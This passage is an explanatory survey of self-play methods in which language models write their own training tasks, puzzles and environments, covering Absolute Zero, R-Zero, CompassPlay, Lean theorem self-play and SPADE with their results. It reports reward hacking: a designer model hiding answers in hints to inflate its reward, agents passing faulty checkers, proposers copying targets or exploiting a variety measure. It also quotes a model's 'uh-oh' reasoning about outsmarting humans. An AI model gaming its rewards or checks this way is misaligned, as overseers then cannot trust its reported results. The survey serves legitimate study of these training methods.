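For 1,308 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote the solution first, combining code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into one program. Once the program ran, GPT-4.1 wrote inputs for it, recorded the outputs as the correct answers, and then described the problem that the program solves. This order guarantees that a solution exists, but any mistake in the program becomes part of the answer key. That can't happen when a puzzle directly defines what counts as correct.

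The other 551 tasks add restrictions to a known problem. After a solver finds a solution, the generator forbids something the solution relied on, such as a particular operator or kind of loop. The solver then tries again, and the generator keeps adding restrictions until the solver fails. A language model does part of the grading by judging whether each solution obeys the restrictions.

Three experts reviewed a sample of 300 tasks and found 89.1% valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about half of the tasks, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro passed fewer than 60%. Faulty tasks can explain only part of those failures. Much stronger models have appeared since.

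The score for each solution is its quality multiplied by its novelty. Quality is 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty compares the solution u with a reference solution v:

novelty = (1 − similarity of embeddings) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common)

If the embeddings have a similarity of 0.8 and the programs share 30% of their sequences, novelty is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. A correct solution would then score 0.9, and an incorrect one 0. Most of the novelty in this example comes from differences in the text of the code, so renaming variables could make a program look more original than it is. However, the resulting rankings agreed fairly well with experts' rankings (correlation 0.78).

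Larger models solved more tasks, but their solutions were closer to the reference solutions. This is compatible with the 2022 finding that larger models wrote more varied puzzles. Haluptzok and colleagues measured the spread of a whole collection of puzzles, while Wang and colleagues measured how far each solution was from a standard one. A model can write about many topics and still solve each problem in the usual way. Reasoning at length helped models cope with the restrictions but helped little on tasks that combined different areas.

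### Puzzles as training data for agents

*Self Challenging Language Model Agents* extends the puzzle format to language agents. A model explores software tools, writes tasks for itself and then trains on them with reinforcement learning. Each task has an instruction, a Python checker and a working solution. It also has several wrong solutions that the checker must reject. These help catch a checker that accepts almost anything, which would pass a test using only the correct solution.

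Training Llama 3.1 8B on tasks it wrote itself raised its success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%. With help from a 70-billion-parameter teacher model, it reached 32.2%. As in 2022, the results show that a model can roughly double a low score by training on its own tasks, with code to check them, and that help from a stronger model can raise the score considerably further.

In the 2022 pipeline, the model learned to write puzzles only by imitating examples that had passed the checks, and received no reward for writing puzzles it could learn from. In *Codeplay*, Teodorescu, Colas and colleagues proposed training the puzzle writer by reinforcement learning as well, an approach that Absolute Zero later took much further.

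## How Absolute Zero trains a model to propose its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a single model as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The model is rewarded in both roles, and both rewards update the same weights. The resulting system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, trains on no problems or solutions written by people.

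### One program, three tasks

Every task has a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Hiding one of the three gives a different kind of question. Take this program, which adds up the even numbers in a list:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

With the input [3, 4, 6, 7], the output is 10.

- Deduction hides the output. The solver reads the program and the input and has to work out 10 without running the code.
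- Abduction hides the input. The solver has to find a list for which the program returns 10. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so [10] or [2, 8] is as good as the original list.
- Induction hides the program. The solver sees a short description and half of a set of examples, such as [1, 2] → 2 and [5, 5] → 0, and has to write the program. Python also tests it on the other half, for instance [8, 3, 8] → 16, so a program that only lists the answers it was shown will fail.

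For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks and is told to write a program and input that differ from them. Python then runs the program to compute the output. The task is valid if the program runs without an error, returns the same output twice, and avoids forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers and the clock. For induction, the proposer receives an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. Every valid task goes into a store that supplies examples for later prompts, even if the task earned no reward.

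### The solve-rate reward

The solver attempts each new task eight times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the proposer receives

reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

If two of eight attempts at a task are correct, the proposer therefore receives a reward of 0.75. It receives 0 if the task is impossible or trivial, and −1 if the proposal fails the validity checks.

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. The formula seems to contradict them, because one success in eight earns 0.875 and four earn only 0.5. But a task that the solver can barely do will often produce no successes at all in eight attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward is

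(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. In practice, then, the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

### Gains by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

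| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models gain more from the training, which Zhao and colleagues take as an encouraging sign for models larger than those they tested. However, the difference in gains comes from mathematics, where the 14-billion-parameter model started below the 7-billion one. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know less mathematics, so its starting score probably understated its ability. Some of its 13.2-point gain may come from drawing out skills it already had.

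### Comparison with human-curated problems

The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4 overall. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. In coding alone, the coder model led the best such model by only 0.3 points, and several models trained on mathematics problems were better at mathematics.

The starting models also differed. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from that version, behind Open-Reasoner-Zero and about level with SimpleRL-Zoo, which scored 46.3 after training on 8,500 mathematics problems. When it started from the coder version, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, well ahead of the 44.3 that another group's model reached with 22,000 curated coding problems. The results support the claim that self-proposed tasks can compete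 with curated ones at this scale, but not that they are generally better.

Zhao and colleagues also report what they call an "uh-oh moment", in which the Llama model produced worrying reasoning. In one case, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They don't say how often this happened and didn't investigate the cause, so the example shows little about whether self-play makes such reasoning more likely. They conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs human oversight.

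### How much the trained proposer adds

To see which parts of the method matter, Zhao and colleagues retrained the general 7-billion-parameter model with one change at a time.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| Rewards for solving only | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

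Rewarding the proposer is the main new idea, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. A model rewarded only for solving still writes its own tasks, and those tasks change as its weights change, but nothing trains it to aim for the right difficulty. Using all three kinds of task and showing the proposer its earlier work both mattered more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that proposing and solving may interfere with each other when they share weights.

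### What "zero data" leaves out

The name Absolute Zero refers only to the data used in this last stage of training. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also supplied one seed task, a function that returns its input unchanged, although they say the model could have started without it. People contributed more through the set-up, by choosing Python, the three kinds of task, the prompts and the rules for a valid program.

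Those rules are essential. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a similar system on deduction tasks with and without the validity check. The starting model answered about 14% of the test questions correctly. With the check, accuracy rose to 71% when Python's output determined the solver's reward, and to 67% when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other attempts, without access to the right answer. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards they tried.

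The solvers failed for different reasons depending on their reward. Those rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers, while those rewarded for correctness had no stable answer to learn because the task pool filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run. Pu and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a tiny invented language in which every program has one definite output. In that language, without the check, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy, but those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

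The damage can also begin before test results show it. When the check let through 5% of the failed programs, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new deduction questions didn't collapse until 40% got through. A good executor can therefore replace human answers, but somebody has to decide which programs it should reject.

### Whether self-play goes beyond the base model

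If self-play teaches a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve even in many attempts. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models by measuring pass@k, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts. The original models did better with many, but their lead was not statistically significant.

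Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 60% but lowers the other to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

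They also argue mathematically that self-play can't produce a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. This limit rules out little, because language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability. In practice, a solution also has to turn up within a feasible number of attempts. The experiments are too small to show whether that would happen with larger models or longer training.

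The proposer did at least make the tasks harder. When Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training, models solved the later ones less often. But the model's output became less random during training, and a model that becomes too predictable stops trying new approaches. In the 3-billion-parameter model, randomness fell faster when the proposer was also trained.

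Chae and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and accuracy fell by 2%. The difficulty the proposer aims for may therefore matter less than the content of its tasks.

### Repetition beneath varied wording

R-Zero, another 2025 system, applies self-play to mathematics questions written in ordinary language, which Python can't check directly. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes the questions, and another copy answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give that answer, the challenger receives

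reward = min(s, 1 − s) − penalty for repetition

The first part is highest when half the attempts agree. R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by shared wording and gives larger penalties to questions in larger groups.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds. With Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The larger Qwen3-8B also declined after an early peak but kept more of its improvement.

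The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty kept falling, which suggested more variety. The penalty measured only similarity in wording, and only within the current batch. A question about chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, but both can require the same equations.

R-Diverse therefore has a language model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names. It compares the programs' embeddings and penalises questions that are similar to those from any earlier round. The solver also trains on some of the old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, Qwen3-4B kept improving for five rounds and reached a score of 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

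This is indirect evidence about Absolute Zero. R-Zero may also have declined because the most common answer is sometimes wrong, which is much less of a problem when Python computes the answer. But R-Diverse also relied on the most common answer and didn't decline, so repetition was probably a major cause of R-Zero's decline. Absolute Zero's main safeguard against repetition is the instruction to write something unlike the six examples, which may not be enough in a long run. Repetition remained a problem even in R-Diverse, where GPT-4o judged 53% of the final questions equivalent to earlier ones.

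Besides repetition, the way answers are scored may also limit progress. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero peaked after two rounds in their tests. They replaced the vote on answers with a judge that scores each response, and trained the judge along with the challenger and solver. The average score on tests with checkable answers rose for ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4. With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 52.7, still above R-Zero's best of 49.6. Most of the advantage over R-Zero on these tests therefore came from having a judge rather than from training it. The judge began as an existing reward model, so "zero data" again leaves out the data used in earlier training.

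### Rewarding tasks that move the solver in a useful direction

Two tasks can be equally hard and still teach different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) presents a proposer reward that tries to measure this difference. It uses gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how each weight affects the model's error on a problem. If g is the gradient for the proposed task and h is the average gradient for a set of reference problems, a small training step on the task reduces the error on the reference problems by roughly

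step size × (g · h)

The dot product g · h also grows with the length of g, so the reward uses only the angle between the two:

reward = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

Suppose a model had only two weights and h was (4, 3). A task with gradient (3, 4) would get a reward of 24/25, or 0.96, because training on it would also help with the reference problems. A task with gradient (−3, 4) would get a reward of 0, even if the solver had the same success rate on both tasks. As in Absolute Zero, the reward applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

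The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each reward, using the same three random seeds. A third version, run only once, rewarded the solver but not the proposer.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

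The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. Absolute Zero's proposer reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, which fits the small difference in the original study. CompassPlay's advantage in coding looks real, but with three seeds and such a wide spread, its 2.7-point lead in mathematics could be due to chance. Computing the gradients also takes time, and after 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, CompassPlay led by less than one point in both subjects.

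The reference set consisted of 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions. The solver never trained on them, but they guided the proposer's choice of which skills to target. A small amount of human data may therefore improve self-play, although it takes the method further from the original idea of zero data.

### A guide for self-play on theorems

The longest test of a trained proposer comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already trained on Lean proofs. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each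 new theorem for its relevance to the original and for clarity. The proposer's reward is

(1 − solve rate) × guide's score

with nothing for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of each batch.

Self-play stayed ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, and extrapolating from a curve fitted to the results suggests that it would eventually prove 7% more. After 8 million attempts, it had also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved. This second comparison favours self-play, because ordinary training had only 4 million attempts and the theorems were selected from its failures. But self-play also did better than repeated sampling from the base model, so training towards difficult targets can extend what the base model is able to prove in practice.

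Changes to the proposer had clear effects:

- A proposer that never saw the unsolved theorems, and had no guide, gave no improvement over ordinary training. It wrote many difficult theorems, but they didn't help with the targets.
- A frozen proposer helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it could write.
- Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the original theorems. These were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little.

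Training the proposer thus mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, probably because the run was long enough for a frozen proposer to fall behind. The guide made a smaller difference. The fitted curves levelled off at 67.1% of theorems with it and 65.5% without it, and each setting had only one run. The guide also depended on people, since Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems during a long trial run and revised its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

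The solver can also cause the loop to fail. With CISPO, a training method similar to GRPO, the solver's answers varied so little that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler method that trained the solver only on theorems it proved at most half the time.

A proposer that can see a target may copy it. In a separate Lean experiment, *CompassPlay* took its reference gradient from a theorem the solver had already proved and showed the proposer that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. This version reached the same number of proved theorems as a solve-rate reward with 40% less computing time, but after 150 rounds it led by only 2,031 theorems to 2,010,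 and each version was run only once.

### Tasks discovered by acting

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended trained proposers to long tasks in simulated apps and households. Its proposer explores the environment, carries out a task and then describes it in words. Completing the task first shows that it is possible, and the final state of the environment becomes the answer key. The proposer also saves states along the way, so a solver that completes three of four subtasks gets 0.75.

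On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written tasks. As in Absolute Zero, the model generated tasks for an environment that people had built, whereas SPADE has the model write the environment too.

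## How SPADE has one model write environments and learn in them

OMNI-EPIC has a frozen model write complete environments, and Absolute Zero trains a model to write short tasks. SPADE, from August 2026, combines the two. A language model acts as the designer when it writes a program that contains a game, its reward and its test for success, and as the agent when it plays the game. Liu and colleagues train the same weights in both roles.

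### A game, a reward and a checker in one program

The word-guessing game from the first section is a small example of the format. In a few lines of code, its `step` function checks each guess against the secret word, gives feedback and assigns the reward. It returns a G for each letter in the right place, a Y for each letter that belongs elsewhere, and a dash for the rest. If the word is "trace", the guess "graph" gets `-GG--` and "lemon" gets `-Y---`. Five Gs end the game with a reward of 1.

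The games from the main training run are much longer, averaging about 320 lines. For one of them, the designer received a physics exercise about heating and expanding a gas and turned it into a laboratory where the agent switches on the heating, starts an expansion and takes measurements over several turns.

In earlier systems, something outside the generated code defined success. People wrote the success measure for Eureka, and Python computed the right answers for Absolute Zero. In SPADE's games, the agent wins whenever the designer's own code returns a win, so a mistake in that code can reward the wrong behaviour.

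### One round of training

The main experiments use games and three sizes of Qwen3 model. Each round produces 24 games.

1. The designer receives a document, a skill to exercise (such as spatial reasoning), and some earlier environments from a memory.
2. It writes a game. Ordinary code then starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. In a separate call, the model reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences.
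4. The agent plays each game 16 times with the hint and 64 times without it.
5. GRPO updates the model in both roles. The agent learns only from the games it played without hints.

The memory holds up to 200 past environments, along with how much the hints helped in each. The designer receives the ones where hints helped most and writes variations on them, so it doesn't start from nothing every round.

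### What a hint measures

The central part of the designer's reward is

regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

PAIRED needed a second player to estimate regret. Here, the agent with a hint takes that player's place. Suppose each game pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

- If the agent has mastered a game, it might average 0.95 alone and 0.97 with a hint. The regret is 0.02.
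- If the agent wins a game 45% of the time alone and 80% with a hint, the regret is 0.35. The agent evidently can play well but hasn't yet learned to do so unaided.
- If nobody can win the game, both averages are 0, and so is the regret.

As in PAIRED, the designer therefore gains little or nothing from games that are impossible or already mastered.

In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's win rate without a hint:

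reward = 0.4 × (regret ÷ 0.15, kept between 0 and 1) + 0.6 × difficulty score

The difficulty score is 1 if the win rate is between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, the score falls linearly to 0 at 15% and 85%. The table applies the formula to the three games above and to two that would teach the agent nothing.

| Game | Wins alone | Wins with hint | Regret | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
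| Learnable with help | 45% | 80% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Guess a coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Guess a password that only the hint reveals | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

An old worry about rewards based on difficulty is that a teacher rewarded for a 50% success rate could just flip a coin and ask the student which side it landed on. The investment firm Amplify Partners attributes this example to Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Regret alone would give this game a reward of zero, but the blended reward gives it 0.60. That is more than any game can get if the agent wins less than 20% or more than 80% of the time, and about five in six games at the start of training had win rates that low or that high. However, the published games include nothing like a coin flip.

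### How a designer could game its own hints

The password game is a way to exploit the hint instead. The model writes the game and reads its code before writing the hint, so it could leave vital information out of the game and put it only in the hint. Regret would then be large even though the agent had nothing to learn.

SPADE has several guards against this. The prompt for hints requires the key insight but not the exact answer. Each play starts from its own random seed, so a hint that gives a specific answer is useless if the answer changes from play to play. The difficulty score also limits the reward for games that the agent never wins alone. Any regret above 0.15 earns the same full credit, so the designer gains nothing by making an already helpful hint more revealing.

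These guards are weak because Liu and colleagues describe no check that the hints obey the prompt. They acknowledge that one published hint gives the solution "almost outright", and that hint raised the agent's average return from 0 to 1. Each hint is also supposed to include the expected answer format, so part of the gap may come from formatting instead of insight.

During training, the share of generated physics games that print the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the designer learned to write harder games. But the designer may instead have learned to move the formula from the game to the hint, which would widen the gap that earns it a reward. Finding the right formula can be good practice, so the change may still have helped the agent.

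The paper also proves that the contest between designer and agent can settle only when the agent plays every valid game as well as anyone can without a hint. The proof assumes that a hint always brings the agent up to this best possible result, and that the agent can learn to do unaided whatever it does with a hint. Once the contest has settled, the agent must have zero regret on the designer's current games, because otherwise it could still improve. If any other valid game had positive regret, the designer would get a higher reward by switching to it, and the contest would not have settled.

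The password game violates the second assumption, since no amount of practice reveals a random password. The proof also takes the hint for each game as given, so it doesn't account for a designer that chooses hints to raise its own reward. It covers only the regret term, not the difficulty score.

### Mistakes in the generated checkers

Reward hacking by the agent is a separate problem. Liu and colleagues list ways to avoid it among their contributions, but they discuss it only briefly and don't count how often the agent won by exploiting a fault. They report that a language model rated 97% to 98% of the games as well-posed and that the designer didn't resort to trivial programs, but neither result rules out a checker that accepts the wrong thing.

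Two of the published tool-use environments have such checkers. In a simulated bank, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the checking account, but the checker accepts payment from any account. The researchers acknowledge that their validation misses such faults. In a customer-support system from late in training, the first instruction is to find high-priority tickets that are still new. The checker tests only whether the database contains two such tickets, so if they are there from the start, any tool call completes the step.

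As the section on Absolute Zero explained, Pu and colleagues found that filtering out invalid tasks mattered more for stable training than the choice of reward. SPADE's filter for games is fairly weak, because a game that starts and keeps running for a few actions can pass even if nobody can win it. Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the right answers, because the tasks it then chose led the solver more quickly to consistent wrong answers. SPADE's agent has a different reward, so its training won't necessarily collapse in the same way.

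### Results on reasoning and code

None of the eight benchmarks supplied training material. Two test competition mathematics (AIME 2025 and 2026), one tests graduate-level science and one tests programming. The other four are categories of Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles generated by programs.

Liu and colleagues trained two comparison models at each size. One trained on a fixed set of games that the same Qwen3 model had written in advance. The other trained on RLVE, a set of 400 environments built by hand. RLVE's programs are fixed, but it adjusts the difficulty of each environment as the learner improves. The table gives average scores.

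| Model size | Untrained | Own games, fixed | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE had the highest average at every size, but its lead over RLVE was less than two points for the two smaller models. RLVE did better on competition mathematics at both of those sizes. With 4 billion parameters, for example, RLVE scored 62.1 on AIME 2026 and SPADE scored 60.2.

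At 30 billion parameters, SPADE's lead grew to 5.3 points, partly because RLVE performed poorly. Training on RLVE lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 61.5 to 56.9 and slightly reduced its science and programming scores. The researchers used RLVE's official settings, and settings tuned for this model might have prevented these drops. Mathematics doesn't account for all of the growth in SPADE's lead, which still rises without the two AIME tests, from 2.6 points at 4 billion and 2.8 at 8 billion to 5.3 at 30 billion.

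About four-fifths of SPADE's total gain at 30 billion parameters came from the four Reasoning Gym categories, where it added between 5.8 and 18.3 points. These puzzles are the tests most like the generated games. On the other four benchmarks, SPADE added an average of 2.9 points, though only about one point on mathematics. These smaller gains are still evidence of transfer, since the games weren't written to resemble science exams or programming contests.

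The score of 58.3 comes from the point in training with the highest average on these same eight benchmarks, so it is probably a little too high. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance. The claim that SPADE's advantage grows with model size rests mostly on the one large model.

### Results on tool use

For tool use, the designer writes a simulated service, its tools, and three to five instructions that arrive one at a time. The agent gets a reward only if it completes every instruction. Here the hint is a plan of the steps, so the agent still has to find the details by calling the tools.

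Training improved all three models on all three benchmarks. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks most resemble the generated ones, but only 3.6 on τ²-bench. No comparison model was trained on a fixed set of services, so these gains don't show whether adapting the environments helped.

Liu and colleagues instead compare SPADE's scores with scores copied from other groups' papers. Besides Agent World Model and EnvScaler, they include Agent-World, which builds environments from material on the web, and AgentScaler, which simulates services based on real software interfaces. The table shows SPADE's scores before and after training.

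| System and size | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, 8 billion | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| EnvScaler, 8 billion | 41.9 | – | 72.5 |
| Agent World Model, 8 billion | 45.0 | 34.4 | – |
| Agent-World, 14 billion | 53.9 | 60.9 | – |
| SPADE, 30 billion | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |
| AgentScaler, 30 billion | – | 61.8 | 60.0 |

The researchers report that SPADE leads the other systems on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent, but only with its largest model. On BFCL, the rivals with published scores are at most half that model's size. At 8 billion parameters, SPADE scores below both rivals of the same size on every benchmark for which they have scores. At 30 billion, it beats AgentScaler on ACEBench-Agent, but the model already did so before SPADE training.

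Even comparisons between models of the same size are unreliable here. EnvScaler and Agent World Model report BFCL scores 15 points apart for the same untrained Qwen3-8B (see the section on generated websites), and SPADE reports 35.4, about halfway between them. On τ²-bench, Agent World Model also used corrected tasks and a different set-up for the telecom customers.

### Why the designer reads outside documents

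A generator that works only from its own output tends to repeat the same ideas. SPICE, a 2025 system with the same lead author as SPADE, addressed this by giving the proposer documents. The proposer wrote a question and answer based on a document, and the solver had to answer without seeing the document. The questions could therefore cover material the model hadn't already learned. Amplify Partners notes that SPICE rated questions by the variance of the solver's results, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p and is highest at 50%.

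SPADE uses documents to write environments instead of single questions. For games, the designer draws on 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science documents, mostly from the web. Some are off topic, such as a person's question about a shared loan, which led to an early game about a family's dispute over a car.

To measure variety, Liu and colleagues use the Vendi score, an estimate of how many truly different items a collection contains. They compare the embeddings of every pair of environments, arrange the similarities in a table, divide by the number of environments, and compute

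Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table. If 24 environments are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/24 and the score is 24. Dividing by the number of environments puts collections of different sizes on the same scale.

Variety was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without them. In the run without documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing little except the layout. Variety in that run rose until about step 100 and then fell, and the agent's benchmark scores peaked at about the same time. With documents, variety was just as high (0.70) when the researchers didn't train the designer and gave it no memory, so the variety came from the documents.

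Liu and colleagues report that Hamish Ivison reached the same conclusion in a May 2026 blog post, *Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play*. He found that a proposer without outside documents ended up writing a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding it for variety failed once it learned to exploit the measure of variety. Giving it a collection of outside documents worked the longest.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer also stagnated early, and that standard measures of wording did not detect this. Restricting the words available to the proposer kept its questions varied throughout the run, without any outside documents.

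SPADE's embedding-based score may overstate the variety of its games. Embeddings pick up differences in subject, and a new document almost guarantees a new subject, but two games on different subjects can require the same reasoning, as Li and colleagues found with R-Zero's questions. In one late batch, seven of the eight games with descriptive names were called a "lab", on topics from radar to quantum computing. Names are weak evidence, but they suggest that the designer may have reused one kind of game with many subjects.

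### What each part contributes

The table shows how the 30-billion-parameter model scored when the researchers changed parts of the method. As with the main result, each score comes from the best point in training.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
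| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

Removing the memory hurt performance about as much as removing the documents, but it did not affect variety. Liu and colleagues say this is because the documents determine what the games are about, while the memory helps keep them at the right difficulty.

The most surprising result is that the version with neither memory nor designer training scored 40.5, well below the untrained model. The researchers caution that this score can't show the effect of training the designer, because the version also lacks memory. But the version that lacks only memory scored 53.2, so without memory, training the designer seems to add 12.7 points, compared with the 1.4 points that rewarding the proposer added in Absolute Zero. It isn't clear why playing an untrained designer's games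 lowered the score so much. The problem may have been specific to that run, so the result needs repeating.

The GPT-5.5 games came from a much stronger model that also had documents to work from. They still gave only about a third of SPADE's gain, and the agent's scores peaked at step 175 and then declined. This supports the idea that a learner outgrows a fixed set of environments. But the games also lacked an equivalent of the memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the learner.

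Training made the designer better at choosing the right difficulty. The share of games that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, even though the agent was improving throughout. More than two-thirds of the games were still too easy or too hard at the end. There is little sign that the games became more elaborate. The programs didn't get longer, and a simple classifier could barely distinguish early games from late ones.

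How much the hints contribute is uncertain. The version with a different reward had neither hints nor a difficulty score. It scored a game by how far the agent's result differed from its recent average for the same skill, which can reward hopeless games as much as useful ones. It still achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain, and the lack of either hints or a difficulty score could explain the remaining 2.4 points.

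Results from the smaller models suggest that the hints may matter less than the difficulty score. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, average regret was below zero for long periods, which means that hints often made the agent play worse. Negative regret counts as zero in the reward, so the difficulty score must have provided most of the guidance in those periods. Both models still gained more than five points. An experiment with the difficulty score alone would show whether the hints are worth having the agent play 25% more games.

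## What the methods share and where they differ

Almost all of the eight cases follow the loop from the first section. Agent World Model is a partial exception, because it repairs code that fails to run but never uses the agent's results to decide what to write next. In the table, ACES represents the puzzle methods.

| Case | What the generator writes | What checks it | What guides the next proposal | Generator | Where novelty comes from | What people supply |
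|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvGen | Game settings, in a JSON form | The form's fixed options | The learner's success rate on each achievement | Frozen | The model's general knowledge and the learner's weak skills | The game and the form |
| OMNI-EPIC | Robot tasks, in Python | Python, a judge of interest and a generated success check | Similar tasks that the robot learned or failed | Frozen | The archive and the judge | The simulator, the robot and three starting tasks |
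| Agent World Model | Software services and tasks, in Python with a database | Test runs, then generated checking code and a judge | Nothing from the agent's results | Frozen | 1,000 scenarios without near-duplicates | 100 website names and the six stages |
| Eureka | Reward functions, in Python | The simulator and the success measure | The success measure and a summary of training | Frozen | 16 independent candidates per round | The simulator and the success measure |
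| Rainbow Teaming | Adversarial prompts, in ordinary language | An overlap filter and a judge | The judge's choice between two replies | Frozen | A grid of risks and attack styles | The grid's categories |
| ACES | Puzzles, as Python functions | Python | The solver's failure rate | Frozen | Combinations of 20 skills | The skills and the puzzle format |
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs, in Python | Python | 1 − solve rate | Trained | Prompts that show earlier tasks | Three kinds of task and the validity rules |
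| SPADE | Games and tool-use services, in Python | Start-up tests and each environment's own code | Regret and win rate | Trained | Outside documents | The documents, the skills and the reward formula |

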